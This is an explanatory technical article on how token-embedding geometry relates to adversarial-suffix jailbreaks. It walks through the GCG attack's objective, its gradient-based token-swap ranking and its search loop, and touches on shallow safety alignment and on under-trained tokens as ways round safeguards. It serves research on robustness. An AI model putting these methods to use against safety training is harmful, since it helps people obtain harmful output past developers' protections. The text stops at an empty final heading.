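# Token-embedding distances and adversarial suffixes: what the first layer of a language model can and cannot tell us about jailbreaks

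## What are token embeddings, adversarial suffixes and the two kinds of robustness?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Its first layer, the embedding layer, replaces each piece of text with a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for inputs that defeat this training. Researchers have tried to reason about such inputs using the distances between points. If a model behaves safely at one point, perhaps it also behaves safely at every point nearby. How widely this idea applies depends on what an attacker can change.

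### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. Developers choose the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, in advance, and V is the number of tokens in it. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, describes the choice of vocabulary as a compromise, because the vocabulary has to carry enough meaning for the model's task but a larger one uses more memory and computation.

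Each token has a number in the list, and the simplest way to turn token number i into a vector is to write V zeros and change the i-th to a one. This is the token's one-hot vector, e. Any two one-hot vectors differ in exactly two places, so they are always √2 apart, however similar the tokens are. Multiplying the embedding matrix W, which has d rows and V columns, by e picks out one column of W. This column, We, is the token's embedding, and its distance from other embeddings can reflect how similar the tokens are. In practice, software looks the column up in a table instead of multiplying. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) points out that this yields the same vector and reduces the work for n tokens from nVd operations to nd.

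For example, with three tokens and two numbers per vector (V = 3, d = 2), W could have the rows (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 4).

| Token | One-hot vector e | Embedding We |
|---|---|---|
| ok | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| okay | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| @@ | (0, 0, 1) | (5, 4) |

The distance between two embeddings is the straight-line (L2) distance, calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. From "ok" to "okay" it is 1. From "ok" to "@@" it is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and from "okay" to "@@" it is √(4² + 2²), about 4.5.

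Real matrices are much bigger. Serret gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per embedding for Meta's Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 tokens and 5,376 numbers for Google's Gemma 3 27B. That makes more than a billion entries in each matrix. Training sets these entries together with the model's other weights, and the distances between embeddings are a by-product. These distances can still reflect meaning. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbours of tokens in GPT2-medium. The neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "Officers", but some other tokens have neighbours with no evident connection to them.

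The embeddings are only where the computation starts. Lee and colleagues describe them as the model's initial hidden state, to which each later layer adds its own output. Two inputs that start close together can therefore end far apart, and vice versa, so we can't tell from W alone how far apart they will end.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and suffixes

Language models learn from enormous collections of internet text, much of it objectionable, and they will reproduce objectionable text unless safety training discourages it. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI report (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), traditional safety training teaches a model a boundary between requests to answer in full and requests to refuse outright. The report found this boundary brittle. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question in one wording and refused it in another that sounded more malicious,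 although both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a scheme that grades the answer instead of the request. It multiplies a safety score between 0 and 1 by a helpfulness score, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. The model may then give a general answer where it would once have refused. Research on adversarial suffixes developed around the older pattern, in which the attacker simply tries to turn a refusal into compliance.

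An input that does this is a jailbreak. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) sort jailbreaks by how attackers make them. In prompt-level attacks, a person or another AI system rewrites the request in ordinary language, for instance as role-play. In token-level attacks, a search procedure inserts or replaces individual tokens, and the result need not read as language.

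Adversarial suffixes belong to the token-level group. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request exactly as it was and appended a string of tokens that a computer search had found. Fu and Wang write the task as a minimisation. Given a request x and a harmful response y, find the suffix s that makes

−log p(y | x ⊕ s)

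as small as possible, where ⊕ joins two strings and p is the probability that the model assigns to the response. A small value means a probable response. The candidates are finite in number but nobody could try them all: with 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens. Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), gets round this by using the model's own gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to small changes in the input, to pick out promising replacements.

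Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can send queries but has little or no knowledge of the system. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the gradients for a suffix search, and the developers of open-weight models publish those weights. White-box analysis is useful even when real attackers would lack such access because, according to NIST, it tests a system against the worst case.

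Safety training has not eliminated jailbreaks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they create attacks and train the model to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes improvements in this technique during 2025 but adds that attackers still routinely devise new attacks that work.

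Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains what it seeks. This rate depends on how each response is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 requests for each, and scored the responses in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when another language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. The rates differed partly because 31 of 50 responses from one of the models just translated the request back into English. GCG had a smaller but still large gap, with 99 successes out of 150 under phrase matching and 40 under the grading model.

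The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because a request usually counts as broken if any permitted attempt succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per independent attempt reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons of success rates often give no sound basis for ranking attacks or calling one system safer than another. A success rate for suffixes is therefore informative only when reported with the judge and the number of attempts.

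### Small changes to images

The idea that nearby inputs should be safe came from work on image classifiers, where it fails. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's classification of a photograph by shifting each colour value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. In the best-known case, the network classified a panda as a gibbon after the shift, although the picture looked the same to a human.

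Their explanation is that many small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a single unit multiplies n input values by n weights and sums the products. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε increases the sum most by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and 150,000 colour values, it grows by 1,050 times the average weight size, although no single value changes visibly.

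Robustness to random changes is different from robustness to the worst change of the same size, because a change's effect depends heavily on its direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on them gives little protection against adversarial ones. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images of handwritten digits. Networks trained on random noise did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%, for two types of noise), whereas adversarial training reduced the rate to 17.9%.

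Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the input must closely resemble a real one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) uses an older definition, any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and stresses that the change need not be imperceptible. An adversarial suffix fits the older definition but only doubtfully fits the narrower one, because anybody can see a string of gibberish at the end of a request.

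### Continuous and discrete robustness

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by a tiny amount, but can change text only by exchanging one token for another, which at the first layer is a jump from one column of W to a different column. The layers above would accept other vectors too. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) defines a transformer, the usual design of language models, both as a function of token sequences and as a function of arbitrary sequences of vectors, which "may or may not correspond to sequences of tokens". Nearly all sequences of vectors correspond to no sequence of tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the columns of W are about 128,000 isolated points in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and no text produces the points in between.

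The limits on the attacker also differ. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that image researchers confined attacks to a small ball around the original picture because the correct answer depends on the picture. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" hasn't fooled the model. A harmful response is unacceptable whatever the input, so a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original prompt, and there is no natural limit on how much the attacker can change. The paper judges that even the easier problem, robustness to small, bounded changes, remains largely unsolved.

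Because of these differences, we need two notions of robustness. A model has continuous robustness at an input, up to a radius ε, if its behaviour stays safe for every change to the embedding vectors no larger than ε, whether or not the changed vectors belong to any token. It has discrete robustness if its behaviour stays safe for every permitted change to the tokens, such as replacing up to k of them or adding any suffix of a given length, however far the change moves the embedding vectors.

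The three-token vocabulary shows how the two kinds of robustness differ. Suppose a harmful request ends in "ok", which the attacker may replace with any token, and the model refuses as long as the vector in that position lies within 3 units of "ok" but complies beyond that. The model is continuously robust up to radius 3. It still refuses if the attacker uses "okay", which is at distance 1, but it complies with "@@", which is at distance 5, so "@@" is a one-token jailbreak. If the radius were 0.9, no token other than "ok" would lie within it, and the guarantee would not cover any change a user could type.

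A model could refuse everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.1 around the point (1.3, 1). None of the three tokens lies in that disc, so the model refuses with all of them and has complete discrete robustness in this position. An attacker who controls the model's computation, and not just its text input, can set the vector directly. Moving it slightly more than 0.2 units from "ok" is enough to get compliance.

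Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness when the ball is large enough to contain every permitted replacement. In the example, a radius of 5 is enough for one position. More positions require a larger radius, because the total distance is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared distances at each position. Replacing "ok" with "@@" at two positions gives a distance of about 7.1, and at twenty positions about 22.4. Whether such a guarantee is useful for a real model therefore depends on how far apart its token embeddings are and how large a radius anyone can establish.

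Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, combine the two quantities. They regard a full guarantee over token sequences as intractable, so they offer what they call a heuristic analysis. It considers only the first layer and uses the distance between each original token and its replacement to bound how much the model's safety can deteriorate. Fu and Wang find a related puzzle in training. Models trained on slightly shifted embeddings resist token-level attacks better, even though the shifted vectors need not match any token. First-layer distances therefore seem to have some bearing on jailbreaks. But what can they show about the inputs that actually break a model, when those inputs can lie far from anything safe?

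## How far apart are token embeddings in real models?

Few papers publish the distances between a model's token embeddings, and those that do use different models and norms. Besides the L2 distance, robustness research often uses the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. In the three-token example, "ok" at (1, 1) and "@@" at (5, 4) are 5 apart in L2 and 4 apart in the maximum norm. For embeddings with d coordinates, the L2 distance is between 1 and √d times the maximum-norm distance, so a figure in one norm gives only a range in the other.

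### Measured distances

The most complete figures come from BERT-tiny, a very small model with 30,522 tokens and 128 numbers per embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured each token's distance to its nearest neighbour in the maximum norm. The median was 0.106, and for 80% of tokens the distance was between 0.072 and 0.134. The closest pair in the vocabulary was 0.030 apart. In L2, the median distance to the nearest neighbour must therefore be between 0.106 and about 1.2.

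Zhang and colleagues use these figures to put their guarantees in proportion. They prove that certain patterns inside the model survive any change of up to 0.001 or 0.002 in each embedding coordinate. Even for the closest pair of tokens, that is only 3–7% of the distance between them. They say the guarantees are meant for continuous changes to the embeddings, not word substitutions.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for a toy classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 whole words. Its radius of 0.0001, again in the maximum norm, was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. The paper also warns against using such distances to measure how hard an attack is. The two are correlated, but a ball in embedding space lets every position in the text move at once,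 whereas a substitution moves one position a long way.

The lengths of embedding vectors limit how close together or far apart they can be. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) plotted the L2 norm (length) of every embedding in gpt-oss (probably the 120b version), a large, recent open-weight model from OpenAI. About 936 tokens have embeddings with a length of around 2, while the longest embedding for an English token, " accordingly", has a length of about 247. Any two of those short vectors are therefore at most about 4 apart, and each is at least about 245 from " accordingly".

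In GPT2, by contrast, the neighbourhoods of the ordinary symbols "$" and "¢" change structure at radii of about 3.8 to 4.0, presumably in L2 (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*). A raw distance therefore means little unless we know how long the model's vectors are.

### Length and direction

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). It can reverse the order of neighbours given by L2 distance. In the three-token example, "okay" at (1, 2) is much closer to "ok" in L2 distance than "@@" is (1 compared with 5), but "@@" has the higher cosine similarity to "ok" (0.99 compared with 0.95).

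Cosine similarity and L2 distance rank neighbours in the same order if we first scale every vector to length 1, as Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. A cosine of c then corresponds to an L2 distance of √(2 − 2c), which is about 1.41 for orthogonal vectors.

*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines between input embeddings in eight language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. More than 94% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, which corresponds to a distance of 1.34 to 1.48 when embeddings are scaled to unit length. Even the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was only 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. This corresponds to a distance of 1.24 to 1.01, or roughly 70–90% of the distance to an orthogonal token. So most tokens in these models are about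 equally far from nearly all other tokens and somewhat closer to a few.

This pattern is likely in high dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, no pair was closer than 20 and most were about 25 apart, whereas in three dimensions some distances were close to zero. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest.

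The same geometry makes embeddings very tolerant of random noise, if we judge by whether a token is still the best match for its own noisy vector. Jia and colleagues added random noise to embeddings with 4,096 numbers each and ranked all tokens by their cosine with the noisy vector. Half of the tokens lost first place only when the noise was about 14 times as long as the embedding. A change aimed at another token can be far smaller. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.49, moving just over halfway from one to the other, a distance of about 0.5, makes the other token the better match. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference between random and worst-case changes in images, but here it appears before the model has computed anything.

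Both measures can matter for a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-2 as normalising its vectors before the first attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens. Normalising fixes the length and keeps mainly the direction. But later layers add their outputs to the original, unnormalised vector, so they change the direction of a longer embedding less. Jia and colleagues work out in detail how shrinking a vector can move it closer in L2 distance to an unrelated token. For example, if a token vector of length 4 is orthogonal to one of length 1, shrinking the first to less than 47% of its length puts it closer to the second than to its own starting point, although its direction hasn't changed.

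### What close tokens have in common

Some close pairs are near-duplicates that the tokenizer creates. Most language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, such as " hi" and "hi". Chen and colleagues, who plot a histogram of L2 distances between token embeddings, report that these pairs are often close together, as are some punctuation marks, blanks and special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. Chen and colleagues expect the model to behave almost identically when one such token replaces another close to it. They add that only a small fraction of all substitutions are this harmless, and that a model could hardly give varied answers to varied inputs if a large fraction were.

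Neighbours that aren't near-duplicates of a token can share its meaning, its category or just some of its letters. Lee and colleagues sorted tokens in GPT2-medium by a measure they call intrinsic dimension. For each token, they took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among them. The table gives some of their examples.

| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
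|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| East | 596 | east, Eastern, West, South |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zipper |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces |
| oit | 635 | mathemat, theless, FontSize |

Random vectors had an intrinsic dimension of about 605 by the same method. Tokens with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have neighbours with related meanings, while those with a higher one tended to have neighbours that shared spelling or nothing obvious. Lee and colleagues judged this by eye from a sample, and they caution that the absolute numbers depend on the settings.

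Even the coherent neighbourhoods are a poor guide to which substitutions are safe. "West" is among the nearest neighbours of "East", and 57 is next to 56, because the tokens in each pair appear in similar sentences. Swapping them can reverse an instruction or change a dose. Closeness at the first layer seems to reflect similar roles, and tokens with similar roles can have opposite meanings.

Some tokens are probably neighbours only because the embedding space has many dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues describe "hubs", points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can become the nearest neighbour of many points while still far from all of them. They found misleading hubs in comparisons between output vectors from several models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only expect the same of input embeddings. The GPT2-medium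 lists look consistent with this. The fragment "theless" appears among the neighbours of "But", where it makes sense (as in "nevertheless"), but also among those of "conspiring" and "oit".

### Under-trained tokens

Another group of tokens can be close together because the model has learned almost nothing about them. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is named after one of these, " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many others exist because the usual kind of tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces, even if those pieces almost never occur on their own.

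The embedding of an unused token depends on whether the model's embeddings are tied or untied. A language model needs one vector for each token at its input and another at its output, where it scores every token as a possible continuation. A tied model uses the same matrix for both, while an untied model learns two. In an untied model, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. With weight decay, the input embedding of an unused token shrinks towards zero. Without it, the embedding stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. The output vectors of unused tokens change at every step, because the model must learn to give those tokens low scores, and this pushes the vectors in a similar direction. In a tied model, these vectors are also the input embeddings, so the input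 embeddings of unused tokens share that direction.

Under-trained tokens can end up near each other for reasons unrelated to meaning. Land and Bartolo used embedding measures to find candidates, then checked each one by asking the model to repeat it. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B (out of 128,256), 800 in Gemma 7B (out of 256,000) and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B (out of 151,646). Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the embedding measures tracked how often each token occurred in that data, even among common tokens.

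Short vectors aren't a reliable sign in every model. In gpt-oss, the group with lengths around 2 consists mostly of reserved tokens and bytes that ordinary text doesn't use. But Finke also found strange tokens among the longest vectors, including Chinese gambling and spam phrases, and GPT-5 and gpt-oss failed to translate many of them. Finke doesn't settle on an explanation, and a commenter on the post warned that many factors affect an embedding's length.

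Distance is a poor guide to robustness for under-trained tokens. Two of them may have almost the same embedding, but closeness guarantees little if nobody knows how the model behaves there. Land and Bartolo note that attackers might use these tokens to get around a model's safeguards by pushing it outside the range of its training.

### Do related models have the same geometry?

Lee and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within a family, which share a tokenizer. They drew the same 20,000 tokens from each model, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated the results between models. The correlations were high in the GPT2 family. In the Llama 3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model had a correlation close to 1, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant hardly changes these similarities. That training normally includes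 safety training. If it did here, a model that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't can have nearly the same embedding geometry, and the difference between them must lie mostly in later layers.

The three larger Llama 3 models in the comparison (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) have untied embeddings. Their input embeddings correlated poorly with those of the other models, but their output vectors correlated well. Lee and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that training updates output vectors at every step but input embeddings only when their token occurs, so chance affects the input embeddings more. The Gemma 2 models also had low correlations, although their embeddings are tied, so the lack of tying can't fully explain the low correlations.

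Local neighbourhoods were more alike. Lee and colleagues approximated each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. Most tokens had very similar weights, and this also held for the input embeddings of Llama 3 and for Gemma 2. The two results are compatible because, if nearly all pairs are close to orthogonal, a correlation over all pairs depends mainly on tiny differences between unrelated tokens. Those differences can vary between two models even when the same tokens are grouped together in both. Lee and colleagues also compared intrinsic dimensions for 500 tokens and found them similar across the GPT2 and Llama 3 families but not across Gemma 2.

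Lee and colleagues used this shared geometry to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states, from one model to another. They fitted a linear map between the two models' output vectors and applied it to the steering vectors. Steering vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B mostly had similar effects in the 8B model. This doesn't establish that adversarial suffixes transfer for the same reason.

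### Do the embeddings form a smooth surface?

Lee and colleagues take their results as a sign that embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat from close up and has fewer dimensions than the space around it. If that were right, we might be able to move gradually along the surface from one token to similar ones. Robinson and colleagues tested the idea by counting how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. On a nearly flat surface of D dimensions, the count grows in proportion to r^D, so a sudden change in the growth rate is evidence against a smooth surface. Around "#" in GPT2, they estimated D at about 53. At that rate, increasing the radius by 10% multiplies the count by about 156, so a small error in the radius could matter a lot.

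The test rejected a smooth surface at 68 tokens in GPT2, 54 in Pythia6.9B, 40 in Mistral7B and 33 in Llemma7B, or about 0.1% of each vocabulary. These few exceptions are enough to refute the claim that the surface is smooth across the whole vocabulary, but whether it is smooth at the other 99.9% of tokens remains unknown, because passing the test isn't evidence of smoothness. A very sharply curved surface could also produce the rejections. The estimated dimension also varied widely. In GPT2, the median was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones.

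This contradicts Lee and colleagues less than it seems to. The intrinsic dimensions they measure also vary from token to token, and since random vectors score about 605 on the same scale, values between 508 and 635 are weak evidence for a low-dimensional surface. Robinson and colleagues also predict from the geometry that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but they leave testing this on actual responses to future work.

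## How does the suffix attack of Zou et al. use the embedding layer?

GCG changes a suffix one token at a time and uses the token embeddings to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the old and new embeddings, so it tends to be less accurate the farther apart they are.

### Why the attack targets only the opening

The attack searches for a suffix s that makes −log p(y | x ⊕ s) small, where x is the request and y is the response the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues set y to an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request, rather than to a complete harmful answer.

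A language model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the probability of the opening is the product of these probabilities. The loss is therefore a sum with one term for each of the opening's H tokens:

L = −log p(y₁ | x ⊕ s) − log p(y₂ | x ⊕ s, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x ⊕ s, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

For example, if an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.072 and the loss is 2.63. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.02.

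Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting a complete answer. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may be less probable than others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work for many. Targeting only the first token, "Sure", would be too loose, because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make that token more probable. Including a restatement of the request in the target opening makes such a change of subject less likely.

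An affirmative opening isn't harmful in itself, so the attack depends on the model continuing as it began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of the answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety-trained models that had to start from the first few tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never otherwise.

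Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. It also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, since harmful text inserted later in an answer can have a similar effect.

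The loss only approximates the attacker's goal. A model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse, so researchers have to judge the answers separately.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

With a suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 2.6 million ways to change a single token. Checking one change exactly takes a forward pass, which runs the model from input to output. One forward pass and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to calculate its gradient, are enough to estimate the effect of all 2.6 million changes.

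To see how, treat the loss as a function of the vector at position i and keep everything else fixed. The current vector is w_i, the embedding of the token now in that position. The gradient g is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate, which give the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. If the vector moves by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately δ·g, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Replacing the current token with token v moves the vector by w_v − w_i, so

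change in loss ≈ (w_v − w_i)·g

This is a first-order estimate, because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature.

In the three-token vocabulary from earlier, "ok" is at (1, 1), "okay" at (1, 2) and "@@" at (5, 4). Suppose the current token is "ok" and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.3, 0.2). Moving to "okay" changes the vector by (0, 1), so the estimated change in loss is +0.2. Moving to "@@" changes it by (4, 3), so the estimated change is −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6. The attacker wants a lower loss, so "@@" looks better.

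The same numbers come out of the one-hot vector e. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that looking up a column in a table has no gradient, whereas the equivalent multiplication We does. This multiplication adds up the columns of W, each weighted by its entry in e. If we increase entry v by a tiny amount t, the vector gains t·w_v and the loss changes by about t(w_v·g). The gradient with respect to entry v is therefore w_v·g, and for all V entries together it is

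∇ₑL = Wᵀg

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. In the example, Wᵀg is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.7). Subtracting the entry for the current token, −0.1, gives back the estimates of +0.2 for "okay" and −0.6 for "@@". Because this subtraction is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect their order, and the search can rank the whole vocabulary by Wᵀg alone.

Calculating Wᵀg takes far less computation than a forward pass. For Llama 3 70B, it takes about a billion multiplications per position, whereas a forward pass takes roughly 70 billion per input token because it uses nearly every weight in the model.

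Entry v of the gradient gives the effect of mixing a small amount of token v into the current vector. No text can make this change, because swapping tokens replaces the current one completely.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had already used this estimate to fool classifiers that process text one character at a time. It represented replacing character a with character b as a vector with −1 in place a, +1 in place b and zeros elsewhere, and multiplied this vector by the one-hot gradient. Changing an average of about 4% of the characters in a news item was enough to make a classifier assign it to the wrong topic.

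Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words, and for these swaps they did limit the distance between embeddings. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change a classifier's output, so it doesn't count as a successful attack. They therefore allowed a replacement only if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word's and it met some grammatical conditions. Under these rules, they found only 41 successful attacks using one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. In the language models that Jia and colleagues measured, the average similarity between a token and its nearest neighbour is far below 0.8, so the same rule would probably leave most tokens with no permitted replacement.

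*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) expresses the estimate in terms of embeddings, as (w_v − w_i)·g, and uses it to choose words to add to a text. Added words leave the original text intact, so the paper drops the similarity rule. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

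*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to find out what language models know. The researchers searched for words that, when added to a film review, would lead a model to fill in a blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. They used the estimate to shortlist the best tokens in the vocabulary, then ran the model on each to see which worked. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. The best prompt contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so gibberish can be effective in prompts that aren't attacks.

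Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the loss and the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, score the vocabulary with Wᵀg and shortlist the tokens with the most negative scores.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, each of which changes one position.
4. Run the full model on each changed suffix to find its true loss.
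5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in the third step. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps from all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference, even when both methods ran the model the same number of times.

### Where distance enters

The size of the estimate depends on the distance between the two embeddings, the length of the gradient (written |g|) and the angle θ between the gradient and the direction of the move:

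(w_v − w_i)·g = |w_v − w_i| × |g| × cos θ

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the predicted change can't exceed the distance times the length of the gradient. In the three-token example, |g| is about 0.36. Swapping "ok" for "okay" moves a distance of 1, so the predicted effect is at most 0.36, whatever the direction of g. For "@@", at a distance of 5, the limit is 1.8. To first order, then, only a distant token can have a large effect.

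The one-hot version hides this, because all swaps look equally long there. The differences in distance come from W.

If a suffix for gpt-oss contains one of the tokens with very short embeddings, the limit for a swap to " accordingly", whose embedding is very long, is at least about 60 times as high as for a swap to another token in the short group. More generally, the score w_v·g is proportional to the length of w_v, so long embeddings tend to get the most extreme scores, both good and bad. This can be misleading in models such as GPT-2 that normalise their vectors before the first attention step, because doubling the length of an embedding doubles its score but barely changes the input to the attention step.

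When a model's embeddings have similar lengths, most pairs of tokens are about equally far apart, so distance does little to separate the candidates and direction matters more. If the gradient g pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical swap would have a cosine of about 0.016 with it, and the best of 128,000 swaps would have about 0.07. Even the top candidate's predicted effect would then be only about 7% of the limit. Real gradients aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide to how far below the limit a typical prediction can be.

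Distance also affects the error of the estimate, which is at most ½Mr². Here r is the distance between the two embeddings, and M is the greatest curvature of the loss (the size of its second derivative) on the straight line between them. For a fixed M, doubling the distance doubles the largest possible prediction but quadruples the limit on the error.

For example, suppose each token has a single coordinate z, the loss is z + z², and the current token is at 0, where the slope is 1. The two candidates are at −0.2 and −2.

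| Candidate | Distance | Predicted change | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 4 |

The second candidate is ten times as far away as the first, and its predicted improvement is ten times as large, but the error in that prediction is a hundred times as large. An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose −2 and raise the loss by 2. GCG avoids this mistake by running the full model on the candidates it samples. If it tests both of these, it keeps −0.2, which gives the lower loss.

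The limit on the error exceeds the largest possible prediction beyond r = 2|g|/M, which is 1 in the example. A token at −1 has a predicted change of −1 and a true change of zero, and beyond that point the prediction has the wrong sign. M is hard to find for a real language model and differs from one suffix to the next, so we can't easily say which swaps lie within this distance. The quadratic formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so the estimate for a distant token can still be accurate if the loss is nearly straight in its direction.

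Rechecking can't correct the estimate when it gives a good token a poor score, because the token never reaches the shortlist that is tested on the full model.

GCG neither measures nor limits how far the suffix moves in embedding space. The image attacks of Goodfellow and colleagues capped the change at ε, and the word-level version of HotFlip used a cosine threshold. GCG fixes only the number of positions, and each can hold any token in the vocabulary. It recalculates the gradient after every swap, so the linear estimate only has to be good enough for one step, and over many swaps the suffix can move any distance from where it started.

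### How accurate is the estimate?

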